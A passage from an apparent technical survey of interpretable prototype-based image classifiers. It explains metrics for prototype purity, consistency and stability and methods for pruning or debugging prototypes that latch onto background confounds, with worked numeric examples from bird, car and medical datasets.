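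ProtoPNet scores 0.443 for coverage and 0.152 for diversity. PixPNet has the highest diversity, 0.450, but the lowest coverage, 0.250, so its prototypes are spread out but often miss the annotated parts. Lin and Wright's model splits the image features into ten streams and compares each of a species' ten prototypes with a different stream, which raises diversity to 0.277. Penalising matches on the background raises it further, to 0.427, with coverage of 0.596 and accuracy of 81.7%. More of the gain in diversity therefore comes from keeping prototypes on the bird than from separating them.

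### When redundancy is a fault

Duplicate prototypes lengthen explanations without adding information, and they cause the model to count the same evidence more than once. A copy that scores 4 with a weight of 1 multiplies a class's odds relative to each other class by about 55, although the photograph contains no additional evidence. The final stage of training could correct this by giving each copy a smaller weight, but the weights on the woodpecker score sheets stay close to 1. Duplicates also make a model harder to correct, because deleting one copy leaves the others in place.

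Little evidence suggests that accuracy depends on duplicate prototypes. Zhu and colleagues' model and Lin and Wright's model are both more accurate than the ProtoPNets used for comparison, though both differ from ProtoPNet in other ways.

Two prototypes for the same part aren't necessarily duplicates. Lin and Wright point out that one may represent the tip of a wing and another a bar across the wing. A head also looks different from the front and the side, and a single vector may not match both views well. A model with only one head prototype could therefore miss the head when the bird turns.

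Alehdaghi and colleagues tested how models handle hidden parts by masking a rectangle around the region that mattered most to each model, covering 10%, 20% or 30% of the image. PCMNet's accuracy fell more gradually than that of ProtoPNet or PIP-Net, which the researchers attribute to redundancy among its parts. For example, if a car's headlights are hidden, the model can still identify the car from its grille and fenders.

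This supports having several different parts that are each informative, rather than several copies of one part, since a single rectangle can hide whatever all the copies match. ProtoPNet, which has many copies, lost accuracy faster than PCMNet. However, PCMNet's training included images with randomly erased regions, which prepared it directly for this test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of duplicate prototypes.

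Rymarczyk and colleagues found that a ProtoPShare model with 600 prototypes was slightly more robust than a much larger ProtoPNet to strong changes in colour, brightness and perspective. Extra prototypes therefore don't seem to protect against these changes, but none of the changes hides part of the bird. None of these studies covered parts of the birds and compared the same model before and after merging, which would be the direct test.

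An auditor can check whether two prototypes match the same place in the same photographs. If they do, the second adds points but no information, and merging them and halving the combined weight would lose very little. If one matches heads that face the viewer and the other matches heads in profile, their scores will differ from photograph to photograph, which is a reason to keep both.

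## Detecting prototypes with an unclear concept

A prototype can be hard to interpret even if it has no duplicates. Some prototypes are mixed, meaning they respond to unrelated things, such as heads in some photographs and feet in others. Others respond to a single thing, but their picture doesn't show which. A picture of a red eye could belong to a prototype for the colour red, for round eyes or for the feathers around an eye.

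Both problems come from the semantic gap between the model's measure of similarity and human perception. An auditor can find mixed prototypes by looking at many of their matches. To interpret ambiguous pictures, the auditor often has to run an experiment, such as changing the colours in a photograph to see whether the score falls.

### One prototype for the sun and the dog

In the PIP-Net paper, Nauta and colleagues show how a mixed prototype can arise. They use clip-art scenes of two children who are happy if the scene contains a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. A person would solve this task with one prototype for the sun and another for the dog.

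A model like ProtoPNet could learn one prototype for both suns and dogs. Its cluster cost pulls every happy scene towards a prototype of the happy class, and the model can reduce this cost by giving suns and dogs nearly the same latent vector. Training on the class labels can't correct this, because suns and dogs both indicate the happy class. The risk is greatest when the model has few prototypes.

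PIP-Net therefore starts training without class labels. It makes two altered copies of each photograph, which a person would still consider similar, and compares how the network distributes each latent patch among the prototypes. The alignment loss for a patch is −log(z′ · z″), where z′ and z″ list the patch's prototype probabilities in the two copies. If the probabilities for two prototypes are 0.9 and 0.1 in one copy and 0.8 and 0.2 in the other, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. The loss is zero only if both copies assign the patch entirely to the same prototype.

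The network could also reduce the first term to zero by assigning every patch of every image to one prototype. To prevent this, a second term encourages the network to use each prototype at least once in every batch. Later training adds the class labels and keeps both terms.

These terms make a sun-or-dog prototype less likely, but they don't rule it out, because both copies of a sun could still match it. *Personalized Interpretability* shows rows of PIP-Net matches that mix several concepts and describes such prototypes as a frequent problem for users.

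### Purity of the ten best matches

To measure how mixed a prototype is, Nauta and colleagues take the ten photographs in which it scores highest and cut a patch of 32 by 32 pixels from each, at the best match. They then use the part locations in CUB to check which body parts have their centre inside each patch. Purity is the share of patches that contain the most common part. Here is an invented example:

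| Patches | Parts with their centre inside |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7, 10 | Beak and forehead |
| 2, 3, 6 | Beak |
| 5 | Forehead and crown |
| 8 | None (a branch) |
| 9 | Belly |

The beak appears in seven of the ten patches and the forehead in five, so the purity is 0.7. CUB lists left and right eyes, legs and wings as separate parts. Purity calculations should merge each pair, because otherwise an eye prototype scores lower when some of the birds face the other way.

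These are the averages for training photographs:

| Model | Underlying network | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 0.13 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 0.35 |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet | 0.43 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 0.44 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet | 0.63 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 0.92 |
| PIP-Net before training on labels | ResNet | 0.29 |
| PIP-Net before training on labels | ConvNeXt | 0.61 |

Among the four older models, those with fewer prototypes tend to have lower purity, which fits the idea that prototypes in a small set have to combine features. ProtoTree's purity of 0.13 may also be partly due to misplaced highlighting, because purity depends on cutting the patch from the right place.

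The last two rows complicate the sun-or-dog account. With ResNet, PIP-Net's purity is 0.29 when it is trained without labels and 0.63 when it is trained with them, so class labels seem to make its prototypes clearer on bird photographs. The underlying network also has a large effect, since replacing ResNet with ConvNeXt raises purity from 0.63 to 0.92. None of the older models in the comparison uses ConvNeXt, so the fair comparison is between PIP-Net's 0.63 with ResNet and ProtoPNet's 0.44.

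A prototype can have low purity even when its concept is obvious. A prototype for bright blue might match four wings, three crowns and three backs. Its purity would be 0.4, although anyone looking at the row would see what the patches have in common. Nauta and colleagues mention "anything bright blue", human skin and tree leaves as such concepts. Low purity is therefore a reason to look at a prototype's row, but not enough reason to delete the prototype.

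High purity can also be misleading. If a prototype responds to both suns and dogs, its ten best patches could all show suns, while the dogs appear further down the ranking.

### Consistency and stability

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, look beyond the top ten. They run each prototype on every test photograph of its own species, draw a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the best match, and record which body parts fall inside. The consistency score is

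consistency = (1 / M) Σⱼ [maxᵢ aᵢⱼ ≥ 0.8]

where M is the number of prototypes and aᵢⱼ is the share of photographs in which part i falls inside the box of prototype j. The square brackets equal 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A prototype therefore passes if one part is in its box in at least 80% of the photographs, and the score is the share of prototypes that pass.

Suppose a species has 30 test photographs, and a prototype matches the head in 20 of them and the feet in the other ten. If the heads score higher, the prototype's ten highest-scoring patches could all show heads, giving it perfect purity. But the head is in the box in only 67% of the photographs, so the prototype fails the consistency test.

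The stability score comes from adding faint random noise to the same photographs:

stability = (1 / M) Σⱼ bⱼ

Here bⱼ is the share of photographs in which the box of prototype j contains exactly the same parts before and after the noise. This measure can detect a prototype that matches the head in every clean photograph but moves to the belly when the image changes slightly. Purity and consistency don't detect this problem because they use only unaltered photographs.

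The table gives the results for models built on ResNet-34.

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

ProtoPNet's consistency ranges from 15.1% to 31.6% across five underlying networks, so on each network, most of its prototypes are inconsistent. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the box for a yellow-billed cuckoo prototype contains the same part in 97% of photographs. The box for another prototype of the same species moves between the wing, belly and feet, and no part appears in it in more than about a third of photographs.

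ProtoPool scores better than ProtoPNet on consistency but worse on purity. The two measures differ in the photographs used, the size of the box and whether a threshold is applied, so an auditor shouldn't rank models by either one alone.

Both newer scores have limitations. A beak prototype can fail the consistency test because many of the birds have turned their heads away. The test also covers only the prototype's own species, so it can't detect when the prototype matches something else in other species. A prototype that always matches the sky can get a perfect stability score, since its box contains no body parts before or after noise is added. The stability score is therefore informative only for prototypes that are also consistent.

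Huang and colleagues attribute some of the inconsistency to conflicts between species during training. A chipping sparrow prototype may learn to match the wing, but training also pushes it away from the nearly identical wing of the field sparrow. Letting each prototype add points only to its own species removes part of this conflict and raises the consistency of their ResNet-34 model from 52.9% to 67.5%. Keeping the network's deep layers better aligned with positions in the photograph raises it further, to 70.6%. Both changes also improve accuracy.

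More accurate models generally have higher scores in this comparison, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee clear prototypes. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) describes many models with equal accuracy and very different prototype quality. It averages consistency, stability and a measure of how few prototypes a model uses, then searches for training settings that do well on both this average and accuracy. With ResNet-50, this search gives an average of 81.4 and an accuracy of 86.2%, while a search for accuracy alone gives 67.6 and 86.4%. Developers can therefore get better prototypes with little loss of accuracy, although part of the gain in the average may come from using fewer prototypes. Once developers choose models by these scores, the scores are no longer an independent check, so an auditor has more reason to look at the pictures.

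### Measuring the effect of colour, shape and texture

A prototype that always matches the same part can still be ambiguous, because a picture of a beak shows its colour, shape and texture together. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, separate these properties by altering photographs in five ways:

| Property | Alteration |
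|---|---|
| Hue | Shift all the colours |
| Saturation | Blend the photograph with a grey version of itself |
| Contrast | Blend it with a uniform grey of average brightness |
| Shape | Bend it along a wave in both directions |
| Texture | Smooth away fine detail with a noise-removal filter |

They adjust the strength of each alteration so that all five change the network's output by the same average distance. Without this step, a large fall in the score might only mean that one alteration was stronger than the others.

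For a single photograph, the importance of a property is the original similarity score minus the score after the alteration, measured at the same location. This is the local score. The global score is an average over all the training photographs in which each one counts in proportion to its original similarity score g:

global score = Σ (g × fall in score) / Σ g

The weighting matters because most photographs don't contain the part at all. Altering them barely changes the score, so a plain average would make every property look unimportant. This invented example has four photographs:

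| Photograph | Original score | Fall after changing shape | Fall after changing hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 3.5 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| D (part absent) | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Global score** | | **0.95** | **0.49** |

For shape, the calculation is (4.0 × 1.5 + 3.5 × 1.2 + 3.0 × 0.1) / 11.0 = 0.95. By the global scores, shape matters about twice as much as hue. But photograph C matches almost entirely because of its hue, so anyone who described this as a shape prototype would misread the prediction for C.

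Nauta and colleagues found a ProtoPNet prototype that depends mostly on shape according to its global scores, but matches some test photographs strongly because of their hue, texture or contrast. The global score describes what a prototype usually responds to, so understanding one prediction requires the local score. If the two scores often disagree, the prototype may be mixed, matching either the right shape or the right colour. But some disagreements come from the photograph, because shifting the hue of a black, white or grey bird changes almost nothing, even if the prototype depends heavily on colour.

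The global scores can also correct a misreading of a prototype's picture. For one prototype that shows red webbed feet, hue matters far more than shape, and the closest matches from other species have red feet without webbing. A viewer looking only at the picture might assume that the prototype represents the webbing. Another prototype shows a red eye but has a low hue score. It matches birds with black eyes because it represents the dark and light stripes around the eye.

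Four prototypes of the white pelican look much alike, but in one test photograph the first depends mostly on shape and contrast, the third on texture, and the other two on hue. An auditor who looked only at their pictures could mistake them for duplicates.

The evidence that global scores carry over to new photographs is weaker than Nauta and colleagues suggest. They compared scores from the training and test sets with a t-test and concluded that the scores didn't differ significantly. But they report p-values of about one in a million or less, which would normally mean that the difference is significant. The test also compares averages over all the prototypes, so it can't show whether any one prototype's scores are reliable. An auditor can check that by recomputing the prototype's scores on test photographs.

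### Separating colour inside the model

A high hue score shows that colour matters, but not which colour. *LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by processing colour separately. One branch of the model receives a grey version of the photograph. The other receives a very small colour version and processes each pixel on its own, so it can't detect shapes. Each branch scores how well every location matches a prototype, between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the two scores at each location and keeps the highest product. If a bird's head matches a prototype at 0.9 in shape and texture but only 0.2 in colour, the product is 0.18, and a viewer can see that colour caused the poor match.

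LucidPPN illustrates a prototype with five grey patches, a bar of the matching colours and five colour patches. Pach and colleagues also tie each prototype to one body part, so a viewer can compare, for example, the bellies of two species.

One test of how much several models depend on colour shifted the hues in CUB photographs while keeping the brightness the same. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%, and LucidPPN's fell from 81.9% to 71.7%, though its grey branch alone stayed at 80.3%. A PIP-Net prototype can therefore have high purity and still depend on a colour without its row of patches showing that the colour matters.

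LucidPPN is less accurate than PIP-Net on birds (81.5% against 84.3%) but more accurate on cars (91.6% against 88.2%). The colour branch makes no difference to its accuracy on cars, which makes sense because the same model of car comes in many colours. The design can't separate shape from texture, so a grey patch of spotted feathers is still ambiguous.

### Showing every patch within a radius

The ball that ProtoConcepts uses to choose pictures for each prototype also determines the scores. Each ball has a centre and a learned size r. *This Looks Like Those* adapts ProtoPNet's similarity formula so that a latent patch at squared distance d² from the centre gets the smaller of two values:

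log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)) and log((r + 1) / (r + ε))

All patches inside the ball therefore get the same score. For a ball with r = 1, the scores compare with ProtoPNet's as follows:

| Squared distance from the centre | ProtoPNet | ProtoConcepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.79 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 3.0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Every training patch inside the ball is therefore an equally good picture of the prototype, whereas in a ProtoPNet the source patch always scores highest. The model needs no projection step because the patches in the ball already serve as pictures of the prototype.

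A ProtoPool explanation for a photograph of a brown thrasher pairs the bird's head with the blue head of a barn swallow. Another match could refer to either the belly or the background. The ProtoConcepts version shows several patches for each match, which make it clear that the model is comparing the pattern on the belly. In the hummingbird example, the patches share a grey head and the transition from the throat to a white breast, but the throat can be red or grey.

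The ball can be too small or too large. In tests with ProtoPool's 202 prototypes, only about 61 had any training patches inside their balls when the initial size was 4.0. The program deletes prototypes with empty balls, and accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.5%. With a size of 4.5, about 188 prototypes remained and accuracy was 85.2%. With a size of 5.0, all 202 remained and accuracy was 85.0%. But larger balls can include patches with different meanings, which brings back the sun-or-dog problem. Accuracy barely changes between 4.5 and 5.0, so developers also need to look at the patches or measure purity when they choose a size.

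### Putting prototypes into words

Naming a prototype would spare viewers from guessing what a row of patches has in common. *Interpretable Object Recognition by Semantic Prototype Analysis* (2024) combines highlighted parts with text descriptions in one explanation. Recent work has tried to generate such descriptions automatically.

*From What to How* (2025) uses an automatic method to label the internal components of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. The same method could label a prototype:

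1. Collect the images that activate the component most strongly.
2. Convert them to vectors with a small version of CLIP, and average the vectors.
3. Compare the average with the vector of each phrase in a fixed list, using cosine similarity.
4. Subtract the average's similarity to an empty phrase, and choose the phrase with the highest result.

Suppose the average for a row of eye patches has a similarity of 0.30 to "red eye", 0.27 to "striped head" and 0.20 to the empty phrase. Subtracting the empty phrase's similarity leaves 0.10 and 0.07, so the method chooses "red eye". That name would be wrong for the prototype that Nauta and colleagues examined, which depends on the stripes. The labelling network works from the same pictures as a human viewer and has no information about which property raised the score. The method also chooses the best available phrase for every row, even a row that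 mixes suns and dogs. A negative result is a useful warning that the empty phrase fits better than the chosen one.

An auditor can test a prototype's name by altering the property it describes. If the prototype represents a red eye, changing the eye's hue should lower the prototype's score a lot.

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) makes concept names part of the model. The training images have labels for concepts such as "grey hair", which people or a vision-language model can supply. The model cuts each image into parts, assigns each part to the most similar prototypes, and takes the part's concepts from those prototypes. It then predicts the class from the concepts alone.

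A table lists every prototype with its picture and its words, and a person checks whether the words fit the picture. This check works only if the picture contains all the information in the prototype's vector. The researchers ensure this by converting each prototype into an image and then recomputing its vector from that image. Halfway through training, they also replace each prototype with the closest part of a real image.

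Several prototypes can share a label. If two are labelled "red", the model treats part of an image as red when it looks like either of them. A concept can therefore cover things that look different, and a viewer can see this because each prototype has its own picture. Colamonaco and colleagues report that their model predicts about as well as other models that use named concepts. The labels still don't show which property of the picture causes a match. If grey hair and glasses nearly always appear together in the training images, a prototype may carry both labels but depend on only one of the two features.

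Linking a model to language doesn't necessarily make its concepts clearer. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) train a model without class labels or text and find that its concepts are more consistent across images than those of models built on language. The model has 1,024 prototypes, uses at most 16 per image, and assigns each location to exactly one. A separate code records how the part looks, so one prototype can represent wheels while the code distinguishes types of wheel.

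Pardyl and colleagues check whether a concept keeps its meaning by selecting a part in one image and searching other images for the closest description. On CUB, the first result with their model shows the right part up to 5.9 percentage points more often than with other models trained without labels. The test needs images with labelled parts, but nobody has to name the concept.

Even a correct name can be too broad or too narrow. Elhadri and colleagues point out that a barb is part of a feather, which is part of a wing, which is part of a bird, and that researchers have no agreed rule for which level a prototype should represent. The name "wing" may be accurate but too broad for a prototype that responds only to one kind of feather. In some fields the right word may not exist. A mammography model can learn to recognise a type of breast tissue that has no established name, and a radiologist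 would then have to judge the prototype from its pictures.

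## Removing and replacing prototypes after an audit

When an auditor finds a prototype that shows sky or a watermark instead of the bird, the obvious remedy is to delete it. This is easy in a model that adds up prototype scores, because deletion only removes one term from each class total. It is harder to know whether the remaining prototypes will rely on the bird or on the same sky.

### Automatic pruning

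Pruning is ProtoPNet's automatic clean-up of background prototypes. Chen and colleagues specify that it must run after projection. The steps are:

1. For each prototype, find the nearest latent patches among the training photographs.
2. Count how many of them come from the prototype's own class.
3. Delete the prototype if the count is below a threshold.
4. Refit the class weights of the prototypes that remain.

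In *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*, Wang, Liu and colleagues follow the original settings of six patches and a threshold of three. The test is easier to pass than it sounds because, after projection, one of the six patches is always the prototype's own source patch. The prototype therefore needs only two of the other five to reach the threshold.

Wang and colleagues pruned three models built on the VGG19 network and trained on cropped CUB photographs. The first was an ordinary ProtoPNet. The second had "support" prototypes, which training places close to the boundary between similar species, and the third had "trivial" prototypes, which training places far from that boundary.

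| Model | Prototypes deleted | Accuracy before | After deletion | After refitting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 666 | 78.2% | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| Trivial prototypes | 701 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 78.3% |
| Support prototypes | 409 | 79.7% | 74.7% | 79.4% |

If the ProtoPNet had the usual 2,000 prototypes, pruning removed a third of them and lowered the final accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. The weights clearly need refitting after pruning, because a species that has lost five of its ten prototypes scores far lower than one that has lost none, and the old weights don't correct for this.

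The support model had 409 prototypes deleted, compared with 666 in the ordinary ProtoPNet, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer of its prototypes show background. That is plausible, but the deletions lowered the support model's accuracy by 5.0 points before refitting, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary ProtoPNet. Some of the deleted support prototypes may have shown useful parts that similar species share. Rymarczyk and colleagues found such prototypes among ProtoPNet's deletions, and ProtoPShare would merge them instead.

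The threshold also has to suit the number of classes. Suppose a prototype matches only background and the other five patches come from random classes. Its chance of passing is about 1 in 4,000 with 200 equally common species, but 81% with two equally common classes. In *ProtoMIL*, Rymarczyk, Pardyl and colleagues adapted the rule to two-class medical images, choosing both the number of patches and the threshold to suit the dataset.

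On one dataset of 1,200 retinal photographs, pruning cut the average number of prototypes from 20 to 16.7. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 64.7%, even though the final layers were retrained. The model still ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones at least as well as before (the area under the curve went from 0.692 to 0.717), so the drop in accuracy may come from the threshold it uses to separate the classes. Developers should check accuracy after pruning and not assume that retraining will restore it.

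### The background that passes the test

The pruning rule checks whether a prototype is specific to one class, but not whether it shows part of the bird. If every photograph of an albatross shows the sea, and few photographs of other species do, all six patches nearest to a sea prototype will come from albatross photographs and the rule will keep the prototype.

The worst background to miss is scenery that goes with a particular class, such as the sea behind albatrosses. A prototype for twigs that appear behind every species adds noise to the totals, but a prototype for the sea can decide a prediction. Researchers call such a cue a confound because it goes with a class in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes something a member of that class. The sea prototype will work well on test photographs that share the same bias and fail on an albatross that has come ashore, so somebody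 has to look at the pictures to find the problem.

### ProtoPDebug: forbidding a concept

*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022) introduces ProtoPDebug, which turns a person's objection to a prototype into a new term in the training loss. In the paper's example, a blue square has been added to every training photograph of the crested auklet. The model learns to recognise the species by the square, so it mistakes a Laysan albatross with a blue square for an auklet.

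A local analysis of the albatross photograph shows the fault, since the square appears among the matches. The correction is global:

1. For every prototype, the program shows the training photographs that match it best, with the matching region highlighted.
2. A person marks each match as a confound, as a good example, or as neither.
3. The program cuts out the marked regions and passes them through the network. It stores confounds in a list of forbidden patches and good examples in a list of valid ones.
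4. It retrains the model to move its prototypes away from the forbidden patches and towards the valid ones.
5. The person inspects the new prototypes, and the process repeats until no confounds turn up.

The person auditing the model can forbid a patch for one class or for all of them. For example, snow might be a fair clue that a photograph shows winter, but a bad one for telling dogs from wolves.

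Two terms do the work in step 4:

forgetting loss = (1 / v) Σ_y max s(p, f)

remembering loss = −(1 / v) Σ_y min s(p, g)

Here v is the number of classes and s is ProtoPNet's similarity formula. For each class y, the maximum is over all pairs of a prototype p of that class and a forbidden patch f, so the forgetting loss penalises the closest match between a prototype and a forbidden patch. The minimum is likewise over all pairs of a prototype and a valid patch g.

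In an experiment with five classes, Bontempelli and colleagues multiplied the forgetting loss by 100. A single prototype at a squared distance of 0.01 from a forbidden patch has a similarity of 4.6, which adds 92 to the loss. Moving it to a squared distance of 1 reduces the added loss to 14. A model that guesses among five classes has a cross-entropy of only 1.6, so a prototype can hardly stay on the forbidden patch, however much it helps predict the training labels.

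The remembering loss could produce duplicate prototypes. It improves only when the least similar pair of prototype and valid patch becomes more similar, so it pulls every prototype of a class towards every valid patch. The researchers turned it off for birds and gave it a small weight in their one medical experiment.

**Coloured squares.** In the five-class experiment, the researchers added squares to the training photographs of three species, using a different colour for each species, and left the test photographs clean. They compared ProtoPDebug with IAIA-BL, an earlier method in which a person marks the relevant pixels of individual photographs. Given one example of each square, ProtoPDebug did as well on the test photographs as a ProtoPNet trained without squares. IAIA-BL did no better than an uncorrected model when three photographs were marked, and did worse than ProtoPDebug even when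 all of them were.

The difference makes sense because a mask marks where the bird is in only one photograph, while a ban on the blue square applies to every image that contains it.

The next experiment used natural backgrounds instead of artificial squares. Bontempelli and colleagues pasted birds onto the backgrounds of other species and looked for the species whose classification suffered most from having backgrounds in the training photographs. They trained a model on the 20 worst-affected species and corrected it for the worst five. In each round, ten people without special training judged whether highlighted patches covered part of a bird or only background. They took about six seconds per image and agreed 96% of the time. A patch counted as a confound if at least 80% of them called it background.

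The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a species' photographs that the model identifies correctly with how often the model is right when it predicts that species.

| Species | Background in the first model | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | Branches | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Green violetear | Sky | 0.67 | 0.93 |
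| Seaside sparrow | | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Cliff swallow | Branches | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| **Average** | | **0.56** | **0.69** |

The share of the strongest activation that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.90. The number of background patches fell from 19 of 97 in the first round to 6 of 74 in the second and 3 of 78 in the third. Three remained when the process ended because a prototype only had to be free of confounds in its single best match.

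The albatross example shows why one round of correction isn't enough. After the first correction, the model began to use the sea to identify the albatross. No prototype had shown the sea before then, so nobody had forbidden it.

Bontempelli and colleagues also corrected a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The training set had 250 positive and 7,390 negative scans, and the test scans came from other collections. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and flagged only obvious mistakes, such as prototypes outside the body or on an elbow. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54.

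The score improved a lot, but from a very low starting point. The test set has 597 positive and 1,147 negative scans. If F1 is averaged over the two classes, a model that called every scan positive would score 0.26 and a coin toss would score about 0.49, so correction took the model from useless to slightly better than chance. Without the remembering loss, the final score was 0.40, so protecting the good prototypes mattered in this case.

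### Proto-RSet: choosing among models that already exist

Retraining is slow, so the person who gave the feedback has to wait to find out whether it worked. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, Proto-RSet, that avoids retraining the network. A Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind that are nearly as good as the best one. Proto-RSet keeps the network and its prototypes fixed and describes all the settings of the class weights whose training loss is within, for example, 10% of the lowest possible.

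With everything else fixed, the loss has a single lowest point, and near that point it is approximately a quadratic bowl:

loss(w) ≈ loss(w\*) + ½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*)

Here w is the list of class weights, w\* is the best list, and H is a matrix that describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. All the lists of weights with a loss below a given limit form an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an oval. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which leaves only a flat slice of the ellipsoid. This slice is also an ellipsoid, so the user can then remove another prototype. If the slice is empty, every model of this kind with a loss below the limit needs the prototype, and the program reports this.

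A user can also require a prototype by setting a minimum for its weight. The minimum cuts off part of the ellipsoid and leaves a shape that is harder to work with, so the program handles removals first.

In an invented example, two prototypes each have a best weight of 1. If these weights change by a and b, the loss rises by ½(a² + b²) + c·a·b, where c measures how much the prototypes overlap. Suppose the user removes the first prototype, so a = −1, and the loss may rise by at most 0.1.

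| Overlap c | Best new weight for the second prototype | Rise in loss | Can the first be removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent evidence) | 1.0 | 0.500 | No |
| 0.9 (near-duplicates) | 1.9 | 0.095 | Yes |

When two prototypes are near-duplicates, one is easy to remove because the other can make up for it with almost twice the weight. This is what an auditor wants if both show the same wing. If both show the same patch of sky, it is a problem because the model can still use the sky to make predictions.

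Donnelly and colleagues keep H small by letting each prototype add points only to its own class. For 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, this reduces H from 160 billion entries to 4 million.

The Proto-RSet experiments covered birds, cars and dogs, with six underlying networks for each. Finding a good ProtoPNet to start from took 72 hours of processor time, and computing the set then took less than 20 minutes in all 18 cases. After that, removing a prototype took a few seconds at most. Accuracy held steady when up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes were removed. At least one simpler method that refits the class weights did about as well, though the paper's text and one of its captions are inconsistent about which one. Proto-RSet's main advantages are therefore its speed and its warning before a harmful deletion.

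Donnelly and colleagues put coloured squares on the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species and trained a ProtoPNet with 1,509 prototypes. They judged that 27 of the prototypes clearly showed squares. Fifty-one people recruited online tried to remove the prototypes with squares. The researchers kept the results of 31 people and excluded the others for finding two or fewer of the 27, or for removing more than two prototypes that came from photographs without squares.

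The 31 people took 33.6 minutes on average, most of it spent looking at pictures. The researchers then gave each person's list of deletions to the other methods:

| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Delete, and retrain the class weights | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
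| Delete only | 0.0 minutes | −6.4 ± 2.9 |

ProtoPDebug has the best average, but its results vary so much that a user could easily end up with a much worse model. Deleting and retraining is nearly as good as Proto-RSet by these numbers, but this version only penalises the weights of the deleted prototypes, so some of them came back.

People removed 80.8 prototypes on average, three times as many as the researchers thought necessary. Proto-RSet handled the extra deletions without much loss. That is reassuring for a tool meant for non-specialists, but at least a third of those who tried the task failed the basic checks.

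Donnelly and colleagues also tested Proto-RSet on a model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven types. The researchers, who are not dermatologists, picked out 10 of the model's 21 prototypes that showed areas outside the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Proto-RSet removed nine, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. It warned that it could not remove the tenth. When the researchers deleted all ten anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

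The warning was correct but easy to misread. It means the model can't keep its training loss low without the prototype, and it would also appear if the prototype had learned a strong confound. A user who sees it should check what the model uses the prototype for before deciding to keep it.

One answer is to give the model replacement prototypes. The program drew 25 at random from the latent patches of the training photographs, but nine of them showed mainly background. The researchers removed those nine and all ten of the original targets, which left 27 prototypes and the same accuracy as at the start. ProtoExplorer, a visual tool for inspecting prototypes, also lets users delete and replace them.

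### Whether the cue is gone

Deleting a prototype removes its contribution to the class scores, but the underlying network still computes the same latent patches. If the network has learned to represent blue squares, it still represents them after the deletion, and any other prototype near those patches can let the squares affect the prediction.

Bontempelli and colleagues found this in their five-class model, which had two prototypes per species. For one species whose training photographs contained a coloured square, both prototypes had learned the square, so deleting both would leave the species with no evidence. When they added a loss term to make the two prototypes differ, one still matched the square and the other matched something meaningless. The model could classify every training photograph correctly from the square, so training didn't push it to learn about the bird. Refitting the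 class weights can't help when neither prototype has learned the bird.

In the larger models, removing a prototype shifts weight to those that remain. When Donnelly and colleagues removed prototype 414 from one model, the weight of prototype 415 roughly doubled. In another model, removing one prototype of the least auklet raised the weight of a second from 5.0 to 9.0. They describe 415 as fairly different from 414, so a gain in weight doesn't necessarily mean that the model still uses the same cue. But an auditor who has removed a prototype that shows a patch of sky should first check whichever prototype gained the most weight.

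They also counted how many prototypes still showed squares after correction, using the deletions of one participant who had found all 27 clear cases. Seven remained with Proto-RSet, or 0.5% of the prototypes in use, and 21 with ProtoPDebug, or 6.3%. The counts are a fairer comparison than the percentages, which imply that the ProtoPDebug model was using only about 330 prototypes, against some 1,400 for Proto-RSet. The participant had not marked the seven that remained with Proto-RSet, and another click would have removed them. With ProtoPDebug, the user can only forbid the square again, with no guarantee that it will work.

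Both methods leave the network itself unchanged: Proto-RSet keeps it fixed by design, and Bontempelli and colleagues froze its main layers so that training would move the prototypes instead. They also turned off projection because it tended to pull prototypes back towards the confounds. As a result, a ProtoPDebug prototype is no longer identical to a patch of a training photograph. A developer who turns projection back on should check that the squares haven't returned.

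Counting pictures of squares can also miss part of the problem. Pixels outside the highlighted box can affect the score, so a prototype that appears to show a head could still respond to the sky around it, and deleting pictures of sky would not reveal this.

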